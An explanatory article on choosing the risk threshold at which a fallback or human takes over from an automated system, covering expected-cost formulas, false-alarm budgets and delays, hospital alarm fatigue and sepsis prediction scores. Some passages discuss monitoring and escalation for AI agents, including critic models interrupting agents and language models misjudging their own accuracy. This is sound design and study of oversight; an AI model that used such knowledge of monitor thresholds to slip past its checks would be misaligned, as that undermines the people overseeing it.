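# How to set the threshold at which a human or a fallback takes over from an AI system

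## What an intervention threshold is and how to calculate one

An intervention threshold is the level of estimated risk above which some mechanism stops an AI system, overrides it, or refers its decision to a human. For example, a car brakes when its software predicts a collision, a hospital monitor calls a nurse, a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software largely on its own) asks its user for permission before continuing, and a chatbot company routes a suspicious request to a weaker model. Braking and switching to the weaker model are fallbacks, meaning safer behaviours that need no human. It is called takeover when a human takes control from the system, and escalation when the system passes a decision to a human.

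These triggers all use a detector that gives each event a risk score, and they fire if the score is above a cut-off. Because detectors are imperfect, any cut-off produces both false alarms (interventions when no harm was coming) and misses (harms that triggered no intervention). A low cut-off causes more false alarms, which wear out the people who respond and interrupt useful work, while a high one lets more harm through, some of it permanent. The right cut-off depends on how common harm is, how well the detector separates harmful events from harmless ones, how bad each kind of error is, and whether the intervention works. A short formula that predates modern AI combines these factors.

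### Misses against false alarms

The trade-off arises because the scores of harmful and harmless events overlap. Harmful events tend to score higher, but some look routine, and some harmless events look alarming. Signal detection theory models the scores as two bell curves, one for each kind of event. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) measures a detector's sensitivity as the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The table below assumes a fairly good detector with a sensitivity of 3, with harmless events scoring 0 on average and harmful ones 3.

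| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 90 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an intervention, and the miss rate is the share of harmful events that don't. The likelihood ratio at a given score is how many times more likely a harmful event is than a harmless one to get exactly that score. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 1 reduces the miss rate from 50% to about 2% but multiplies false alarms by more than 100. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful events caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off only moves a system along its curve, so reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better detector.

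Unlike those two rates, precision, the share of interventions that were warranted, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of events checked by the trigger in which harm is coming. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) works through a surveillance system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, and so matches five on average. The false-alarm rate is only about 0.023%, but in a city of a million innocent people that still means about 226 false alarms. If the city also had ten real targets and the system caught all of them, its precision would be about 4%.

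### The expected-cost rule

Let q be the probability that a particular event is harmful, given its score. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a miss, and suppose for now that a warranted intervention costs nothing and always works. Intervening then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, because it costs something only if the event was harmless. Holding back has an expected cost of q × L. Intervening is cheaper when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × c, which rearranges to

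q > c / (c + L).

That fraction is the intervention threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. Machine-learning papers such as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credit the rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In the equivalent rule in medicine, a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this rule to Pauker and Kassirer. The two formulas are identical if B is replaced with L and H with c.

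The threshold is often far below one half, so following the rule means intervening on many events that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Costs can be measured in wasted time or severity of illness instead of money, as long as the costs of both errors use the same unit and baseline. Baselines are easy to mix up. Elkan found a published credit data set whose cost table listed a cost of 0 for refusing a bad borrower and 1 for refusing a good one, though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The table's creators had measured forgone profit and lost principal from different baselines.

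Signal detection theory puts the same threshold in terms of evidence. Write p for the base rate. The trigger should fire when the likelihood ratio of the event's score exceeds

(1 − p)/p × c/L.

The first factor is the odds against harm before anyone looks at the score, and the second is the cost ratio. Meyer and Kuchar note that the product of the two equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best setting. A designer who has measured the curve can therefore keep lowering the cut-off until one more percentage point of false alarms would add fewer percentage points of detection than this product. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give a version with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. In that version, c is the value of staying silent minus the value of intervening when the event is harmless, and L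 is the value of intervening minus the value of staying silent when the event is harmful.

The probability form of the rule needs scores that are real probabilities and don't merely rank events, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. A detector is calibrated if, among the events it rates at 1%, about 1% turn out harmful. Training often breaks calibration, because developers commonly rebalance the training data so that harm is far more frequent there than in use. Elkan proved a correction that amounts to multiplying the detector's odds of harm by the base-rate odds in use and dividing by the base-rate odds in the training data. For example, if a detector is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless events and then used where one event in 100,000 is harmful, a score of 99% means a probability of harm of about 0.1%. A developer who cannot calibrate the detector can instead search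 past data for the cut-off with the lowest total loss.

Language models are also poorly calibrated when they judge their own reliability. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight models made predictions about loans, hotel bookings and similar matters, then chose whether to act or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which a model escalated half of the time ranged from about 54% to over 90%, and neither size nor architecture predicted it. Training one model to write out the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time.

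### Interventions that cost something, or fail

Most interventions cost something even when warranted, and many work only part of the time. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, built both facts into a cost model for alarms in business processes such as loan applications. Say that every intervention costs k, a needless one costs an extra c, and a warranted one averts only a share e of the loss. Comparing expected costs as before, intervening pays when

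q > (k + c) / (e × L + c).

With k = 0 and e = 1, this reduces to the simple rule. If L is large, halving the effectiveness roughly doubles the threshold. If k is greater than e × L, no probability of harm is high enough to justify intervening. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for AI agents is to escalate when the chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This is the special case in which review always works and a needless review costs no more than a warranted one.

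The extra cost c varies widely between settings. A bank that blocks a customer's card by mistake may lose the customer, so Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues set c to the customer's assets multiplied by the chance that the customer leaves. A Dutch benefits agency in the same study has no competitors, so they set c to zero and counted only staff time. They suggest that the bank use two thresholds, phoning the customer when fraud is possible and blocking the card when it is nearly certain.

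Some interventions also do damage. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a critic model interrupted AI agents that it rated as likely to fail. If r is the share of failing runs that interruption rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins, interruption raises the overall success rate only if the agent's failure rate without it exceeds d/(r + d). This is the formula c/(c + L) with d in place of c and r in place of L. The critic ranked a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time, but interruption still cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points on a question-answering test. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, interruption rescued 12% of another agent's failures and ruined 56% of its successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. That agent failed about 89% of the time, which is above the threshold, and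 in the full test interruption raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

A risk score alone cannot distinguish these situations, because intervening may help in one and not in another with the same risk of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. This reduced the value lost relative to the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09 on the same household simulation, but the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

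### A worked example

The harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate because much of it occurs outside the event itself. False alarms use up the attention of the people who answer them. They also reduce trust, and people who have answered many needless alarms respond less to the next one, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. If the AI system learns from experience, an intervention also deprives it of training data on what the blocked action would have led to.

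Lost attention and lost trust affect the calculation because they make each alarm less effective when there are many. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The simple rule then puts the threshold at 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The designer can choose a loose trigger, which catches 99% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 1%, or a strict one, which catches 80% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

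| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.9 | 8 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 0.8% |
| Net benefit with a perfect reviewer | about 89,000 | about 79,000 |
| Net benefit with a tiring reviewer (invented figures) | about −5,000 | about 71,000 |

If a reviewer stops every flagged harm, the loose trigger prevents losses of 99,000 and costs 10,000 in false alarms, while the strict one prevents 80,000 and costs 1,000. The loose trigger is better, with a net benefit of 89,000 compared with 79,000. The likelihood-ratio form gives the same result. The required ratio is 99,999 × 1/10,000, or about 10. Going from the strict trigger to the loose one adds 19 percentage points of detection and 0.9 percentage points of false alarms, a ratio of about 21, which exceeds the required ratio.

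Now suppose the reviewer tires, stopping 90% of flagged harm when there are 1,000 alarms to read but only 5% when there are 10,000. These percentages are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The strict trigger then prevents 7.2 harms, for a net benefit of about 71,000. The loose trigger prevents about half of one harm, which is worth 4,950, and costs 10,000. It would match the strict trigger only if the reviewer still stopped 82% of flagged harm after 10,000 alarms. With the tired reviewer, the loose trigger is worse whatever the cost of a miss, L, because it prevents fewer harms and raises more false alarms.

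Real reviewers also fall short of the ideal in how they set their cut-offs and use alarms. An alarm should make a reviewer more willing to judge a case harmful, by an amount that depends on how good the alarm is. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people adjusted their cut-offs too little for base rates and payoffs, gave good alarms too little weight, and gave worthless ones too much. Even an ideal reviewer may add little to a good alarm. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a human with a sensitivity of 1 and an alarm with a sensitivity of 2 reach a combined sensitivity of at most 2.06.

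### Fixing a false-alarm budget instead

Often nobody can estimate L convincingly. The alternative, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach, is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then minimise misses within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains that this approach requires a chosen limit on one kind of error instead of the known costs that the cost rule requires. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026) frames the detection of movements with wireless signals this way, minimising missed events under caps on false alarms per minute and sensing effort. For a human reviewer, the natural limit is the number of alarms one person can read properly in a day. In the worked example, a limit of 1,000 false alarms selects the strict trigger without an estimate of L.

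A budget still implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The strict trigger catches 1.9 fewer harms than the loose one and avoids 9,000 false alarms. If the reviewer never tires, choosing it makes sense only if a miss is less bad than about 4,700 false alarms. This number is worth working out for any budget that someone picked because it was round.

The budget also puts no limit on the other error rate. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tested the standard method on criminal reoffending data, and holding one error rate to 25% left the other well above that. They propose leaving uncertain cases undecided and referring them for further assessment, which let them hold both error rates under 25% among the decided cases. Doctors have long used a similar middle band. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980)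 derives two thresholds, with further testing for patients whose probability of disease lies between them. An AI system could likewise run a slower, more expensive check on cases with middling scores before involving a person.

A threshold that keeps the error rate under a limit on test data may not do so in use. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that keeping the measured error rate under a limit often leaves the true rate much higher. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tuned failure monitors for simulated robot arms to a 5% false-alarm rate, but on fresh data one monitor's rate was about 7% and another's was 26.5%.

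The same study calculated the false-alarm rate above which the robots' alarms would do more harm than good. In the simple cost model used above, this break-even rate is p/(1 − p), times the share of harms caught, times L/c. For the loose trigger with a perfect reviewer, it is 9.9%, because each miss does so much harm. The robots' failures did little harm, since a failed attempt merely ran out of time, whereas a false alarm threw away a good attempt and started another. So although 11% to 14% of attempts failed, the break-even rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately.

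### How long a signal must persist

Most triggers have a second setting, which is how long the score must stay above the cut-off before the trigger fires. This delay prevents a momentary spike from firing the trigger. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring two in a row would reduce that chance to 0.01%. Neighbouring readings usually share the same noise, so the real reduction is smaller. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tuned the cut-off and the delay together, allowing delays of up to seven events, and found that waiting could lower the net cost compared with firing at once.

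A stricter threshold causes more misses and later detection. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) describes a monitor that watches 20 links in a network over 151 overlapping time windows. With so many readings, even a strict test on each one gave a false-alarm rate of 0.90 per harmless run. A higher cut-off and a longer persistence rule reduced the rate to 0.10. Misses rose from none in 40 runs at the loosest setting to 18 in 40 at the strictest.

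Waiting can also make the intervention less effective. The Dutch benefits agency cannot always recover money it has already paid out, so every month of delay lowers e. For this reason, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues also tried cut-offs that vary with how far a case has progressed.

### When the harm is irreversible

If the damage can be repaired, L is the cost of the repair plus any losses in the meantime. Otherwise, L is the full value of what is lost. Irreparable damage lowers the threshold because a person can usually correct a false alarm by letting the action go ahead later. Raising L in the worked example from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 0.1. With a perfect reviewer, the system should now intervene by default, unless the score is at least ten times likelier for a harmless action than for a harmful one.

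The formula stops being useful if L grows without bound, because c/(c + L) then falls to zero and the rule becomes to intervene whenever there is any chance of harm. Hardly any real action has a risk of exactly zero, so the system would almost never act. An unbounded L also makes imperfect triggers impossible to compare, since a trigger that misses one harm in a thousand and one that misses half of them both have an infinite expected loss. Stopping can also do irreversible harm, as when a doctor withholds a treatment the patient needed. Then c has no bound either, and the fraction has no definite value.

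The expected-cost rule therefore requires a finite L, however large. A designer who refuses to name one can reverse the Neyman-Pearson approach by capping the miss rate and minimising false alarms under that cap. But the miss rate is hard to measure when harmful actions are rare. Ten in a million are too few to reliably distinguish a trigger that catches 80% of them from one that catches 95%, and when the harm is irreversible, nobody wants to collect more examples. For some actions, it may be better to remove the system's ability to take them than to rely on a threshold.

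Irreversibility also sets a deadline for intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of their simulated robots at short intervals and reran each attempt from every saved point to find the last moment at which it still had at least an even chance of success. Of 66 failed attempts by one robot model, only 14 had such a moment if the robot carried on as before. With a scripted recovery move also available, 34 did, and the median last moment came at step 64 of 220. Every monitor they tested raised its alarm after the deadline for carrying on in more than half of the cases they could compare, partly because the chance of success dropped so early. After that moment, e is close to zero, so an alarm prevents almost nothing and still has drawbacks. A designer therefore has to choose the cut-off and the persistence delay together, working backwards from the last moment at which stopping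 still helps.

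## Hospital alarms: bedside monitors and sepsis warnings

Bedside monitors apply a simple cut-off and delay to one measurement at a time, such as heart rate, and call a nurse when it stays out of range for longer than the delay. Hospitals have adjusted these settings for decades, and researchers have counted the resulting alarms and, less often, the emergencies missed under the new settings. Many hospitals now also run software that combines dozens of measurements into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a clinician when the score passes a cut-off.

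### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A monitor reads heart rhythm through electrodes on the chest, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen) through a clip on the finger, and blood pressure through an arm cuff or a tube in an artery. Each measurement has a lower alarm limit, an upper one or both. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023) studied the operating rooms of a women's hospital in Helsinki, where the lower limits were 90% for oxygen saturation, 80 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) and 40 beats a minute for heart rate. The monitors averaged oxygen saturation over 12 seconds, then waited another 5 seconds before sounding an alarm. Heart-rate alarms did not have this 5-second delay. Monitors also check the heart trace for dangerous rhythms, and they raise technical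 alarms when an electrode comes loose or the signal is too noisy to read.

Some needless alarms come from a wrong measurement. A patient brushing their teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. Others come from a correct measurement that needs no response, such as when a patient's oxygen dips for a few seconds and recovers. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, reserve "false" for wrong measurements and call the accurate but needless alarms "non-actionable". Other hospital researchers use "non-actionable" for both. An amendment to the international standard for medical alarms, summarised in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, defines an actionable alarm as one that calls for an intervention within a set time to prevent or counteract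 a patient's deterioration.

For choosing a threshold, an alarm counts as false if no harm was coming, whether the measurement was wrong or accurate. Better electrodes and short delays prevent many of the alarms caused by wrong measurements. When the reading is accurate but needs no response, the remedy is usually a different limit or a longer delay.

### How many alarms there are, and how many matter

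The most complete alarm count comes from five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients over 31 days, 2.56 million in total. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital, with 771 in one intensive care unit. Outside intensive care, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives a figure of up to 152 per child per day. These totals are only roughly comparable, because studies differ in whether they count silent and technical alarms.

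A few patients can account for a large share of alarms. One patient in San Francisco had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, and nobody changed the monitor's upper limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for high heart rate and nearly as many for the irregular rhythm. Alarms of all kinds averaged 211 an hour over six days.

The usual source figure for articles on alarm fatigue is that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, as Fernandes, Miles and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*. The articles often report this as the share of alarms that are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* also quotes a similar range, 86% to 99.5%, as if it counted only false alarms, which makes the monitors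 look less accurate than they are.

Two older counts from intensive care separate the categories. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes one in which 86% of 2,942 alarms were technically false, 6% were accurate but irrelevant, and 8% were clinically significant. In the other, Lawless counted 2,176 alarms in a children's unit, of which 68% were false, 26% were set off by staff handling the patient, and 5% led to a change in treatment. More than 90% of alarms were needless in both counts, but the share due to wrong measurements alone differed by 18 percentage points.

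The range also depends on the ward. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) collected 24 observational studies in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*. Staff or researchers judged under 1% to 26% of alarms actionable in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, and only 1% on one children's ward. These figures measure precision, the share of alarms that were warranted. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them because none of the studies counted the harmless moments when no alarm sounded.

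A limit with low precision can still be right. Drew and colleagues had nurse researchers check 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms, and 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven recorded traces, supplied 45% of the alarms, so another month might have given a different figure. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping. Only 502 were real, and excluding one unusual patient, only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Counting only those 12 gives a precision of about 0.3%. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients involved died. Answering every such alarm is worthwhile if reaching one of these patients in time outweighs about 320 needless responses, provided that the nurses keep responding.

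### Lower limits and longer delays

Lowering the oxygen level that triggers an alarm means fewer alarms, but it can also let a patient get worse before anyone comes. *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 647 patients in a surgical recovery room. Half had an alarm limit of 90% oxygen saturation and half had 85%. The lower limit cut alarms from 1,007 to 395, but the share of patients who spent more than a minute at or below 85% rose from 2% to 6%, and the share who spent that long at or below 90% rose from 11% to 20%.

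With the lower limit, about 13 more patients had a severe episode and there were about 610 fewer alarms, or roughly 47 fewer alarms for each additional patient harmed. The lower limit is worth using only if one severe episode is less bad than 47 alarms. The share of alarms that were false fell only from 33% to 28%, because the lower limit removed almost as large a share of the accurate alarms as of the false ones. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman advised against using the 85% limit routinely.

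A delay filters out false alarms better than a lower limit does, because wrong readings tend to be short. The trial's recordings from the 90% group suggest that waiting 15 seconds before sounding would have cut alarms by 60%, about as much as the lower limit did. In a follow-up study of recordings from 200 patients, *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998), a 6-second delay removed almost half of all alarms. An 18-second delay removed about as many as lowering the limit to 85% did, and more of those it removed were false. However, no patient in either study was monitored with the delay. Paine and colleagues note that it would have postponed the warning for patients whose oxygen dropped suddenly and severely. A monitor could reduce that risk by waiting less when the drop is deeper.

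The Helsinki study estimated the effects of both settings for three common alarms. It covered 562 patients over four weeks, and the monitors raised 6,571 alarms, or 11.7 per patient. More than 70% of these were technical.

| Alarm | Change in limit | Cut from the lower limit | Cut from 10 more seconds of delay | Cut from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
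| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

(The article's discussion section gives 8% for the lower heart-rate limit, but the data show 82%.) Jämsä and colleagues call these figures "hypothetical maximums". They knew the reading when each alarm began, but not how far it fell afterwards. A patient whose saturation was 89% when the alarm sounded may have then fallen to 87%, which would have set off an alarm at the lower limit too.

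They favour delaying alarms over lowering the alarm limits. The oxygen results support this better than the blood-pressure results do, because a cuff takes one reading at a time and a ten-second delay seldom changes anything. Lowering the limits for blood pressure and heart rate may also be unsafe. In an earlier survey they cite, anaesthetists put reasonable lower limits at 88% for oxygen saturation, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats a minute for heart rate. The blood-pressure and heart-rate limits are more sensitive than the hospital's existing settings, which already produced hundreds of alarms.

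A larger simulation found the same pattern for oxygen alarms. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, replayed 44,900 hours of recordings from 962 patients. Moving from a limit of 90% with a 15-second delay to 88% with a 25-second delay cut alarms by 62%. The share of alarms for dips that corrected themselves within a minute fell from 71% to 27%. This suggests that the change mostly removed alarms for brief dips, but the recordings cannot show whether any patient would have been harmed because a nurse arrived later.

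### Which studies looked for missed emergencies

Most research on alarm settings measures only the reduction in alarms, which any looser setting will produce, and not whether more emergencies are missed as a result.

| Study | Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) | Oxygen limit from 90% to 85% | 61% fewer | Measured: three times as many severe episodes |
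| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998) | Simulated delays, filters and limits | Up to 82% fewer | Not measured |
| Jämsä and colleagues | Estimated limits and delays | 55% to 97% fewer with both, at most | Not measured |
| Lansdowne and colleagues | Simulated oxygen limits and delays | 62% fewer at 88% and 25 seconds | Not measured |

Five of the eight intervention studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed checked safety in some way. On one children's ward, a package of changes cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient-day, and staff reported no missed acute deterioration. After another hospital introduced oxygen monitoring for all patients on a ward, with wide limits and delays, emergency rescues there fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. This is good evidence for adding a monitor with loose settings to a ward where many patients had none, but it does not show that loose settings are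 safer than tight ones.

"No missed emergencies" is also weak evidence when emergencies are rare. A ward that averages two a year could easily have none in a few months, whatever its alarm settings. The recovery-room trial could detect a difference because it measured a more frequent event, low oxygen lasting over a minute, instead of deaths or cardiac arrests.

More recent research has not filled the gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of nursing interventions in intensive care, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025. Software developers have published more. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviewed 69 studies, but most tried to remove technically false alarms rather than accurate alarms that need no action.

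### Why new settings did not cure alarm fatigue

Staff may not notice a drop in alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot in a 20-bed heart and transplant unit. The team changed 17 default settings on all the unit's monitors except one, which they missed by mistake, and gave nurses extra training. The new settings averaged oxygen readings over 10 seconds and switched off several alarms for extra heartbeats. Over ten weeks, the targeted alarms fell by about a third, from 88 to 59 per patient-day.

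The nurses' views hardly changed. Of the 24 who answered both surveys, 23 said before and after the change that nuisance alarms disrupted care. The number who said such alarms reduced trust and led staff to switch alarms off rose from 21 to 22. The number who said nuisance alarms were frequent fell from 24 to 18, but Sowan and colleagues counted only a shift of at least eight nurses as meaningful. Half the nurses still wanted more training on the monitors.

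There are several possible reasons. Fifty-nine alarms a day is still a lot, and the count left out ventilators, pumps and every monitor alarm outside the targeted group. Oxygen alarms did not fall, despite the averaging. One alarm the team had switched off became more frequent, probably because nurses switched it back on. The pilot had no comparison unit, did not adjust for how ill the patients were and did not measure missed events, so it shows only that this reduction did not noticeably change attitudes in one small group.

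The usual alternative to a new default is to set limits for each patient. This is attractive because alarms are concentrated in a few patients. In Lansdowne and colleagues' recordings, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate at the 90% limit. The nurses and doctors whom Balzer and colleagues surveyed also wanted different limits for different conditions, typically choosing an oxygen limit of 88% for patients with chronic lung disease and 92% for patients who had just been resuscitated.

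Staff often adjust limits too late and by too little. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, reanalysed the San Francisco data for the 337 patients who had heart-rate alarms. Staff changed the limits for 51% of them, after a median of 17.9 hours. The median change was 5 beats a minute at the upper limit and 1 beat at the lower. Alarms were no less frequent afterwards. In one case, a nurse lowered a limit from 50 to 48 beats a minute after two alarms, but the patient's heart rate hovered just below 48 and set off 41 more in the next 2.6 hours.

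### Do needless alarms make nurses respond less?

The main fear about needless alarms is that staff will stop answering real ones. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press covered in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the cardiac arrest, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators said that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a US database of medical device reports. Such reports establish that alarms fail to save people, but not how often the cause is fatigue rather than a loose cable, a bad setting or a shortage of nurses.

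Studies of response times give more direct evidence. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of care at a children's hospital. Paine and colleagues, summarising the results, report that nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had faced more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, both in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 58 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the others.

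Neither study proves that nurses had learned to distrust the alarms, often called the "cry wolf" effect, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms is also busier and may be at another bedside. Voepel-Lewis and colleagues' data suggest that workload is the better explanation, since response time rose with the total number of alarms but was not associated with exposure to false ones. Paine and colleagues found only these two studies that tested the relationship between alarm exposure and response time, and described both as small.

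In a later study by Bonafide's group at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable, according to the hospital. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, in about 1.2 minutes according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. They were also faster if they had already responded to an alarm from the same patient or were caring for only one patient. This looks more like triage than general numbness to alarms. The nurses seem to have used what they knew about the patient and the type of alarm to guess which alarms mattered, and they were mostly right.

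The study still found signs of fatigue. Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift, and nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure over the last few hours. If so, comparing a nurse's busy and quiet afternoons would miss most of the effect, and a new alarm setting might take months or years to restore nurses' attention. Triage can also fail. In another study in Paine and colleagues' review, staff on a children's ward did not respond within a minute to 41% of the alarms that the monitors classed as crises, although some of those alarms were probably false.

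Laboratory experiments can vary an alarm's reliability while keeping the workload fixed, which is not possible on a ward. Bliss's experiments showed that people's willingness to respond to an alarm rises with its reliability. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms and misses harm trust in different ways. False alarms give staff reason to doubt the next alarm, while misses give them reason to keep checking the patient even when no alarm sounds. A stricter cut-off, which produces fewer false alarms but more misses, can therefore make staff take alarms more seriously but also require them to watch patients more closely between alarms.

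The ward studies show delays of seconds or minutes. None of them measured how the share of real emergencies that go unanswered changes with the number of alarms, which decided between the two triggers in the earlier worked example. There is good reason to think the share rises with more alarms, but little basis for saying how steeply.

### Sepsis scores

A sepsis model replaces the limits on single measurements with one estimate of risk. The most widely used one in the US comes from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but it did poorly when outsiders tested it. A common measure of such models is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical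 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version ranged from 47% to 83% on this measure.

One likely reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little information. In the cost model, an alert triggered by that rise can have good precision and still prevent almost none of the loss.

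Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, they found the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

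| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The same level of detection required a cut-off score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied its cut-off from another could have many more misses or false alarms than it expected, even with a locally tuned model. Precision also depends on the base rate. In the table, MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate, but Oregon and Emory had better precision because sepsis was more common among their patients.

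When both versions were set to detect 60% of cases, precision across the four sites was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. Hospitals that switched could therefore roughly halve their false alarms without missing more cases, which they could not have done by changing the first version's cut-off.

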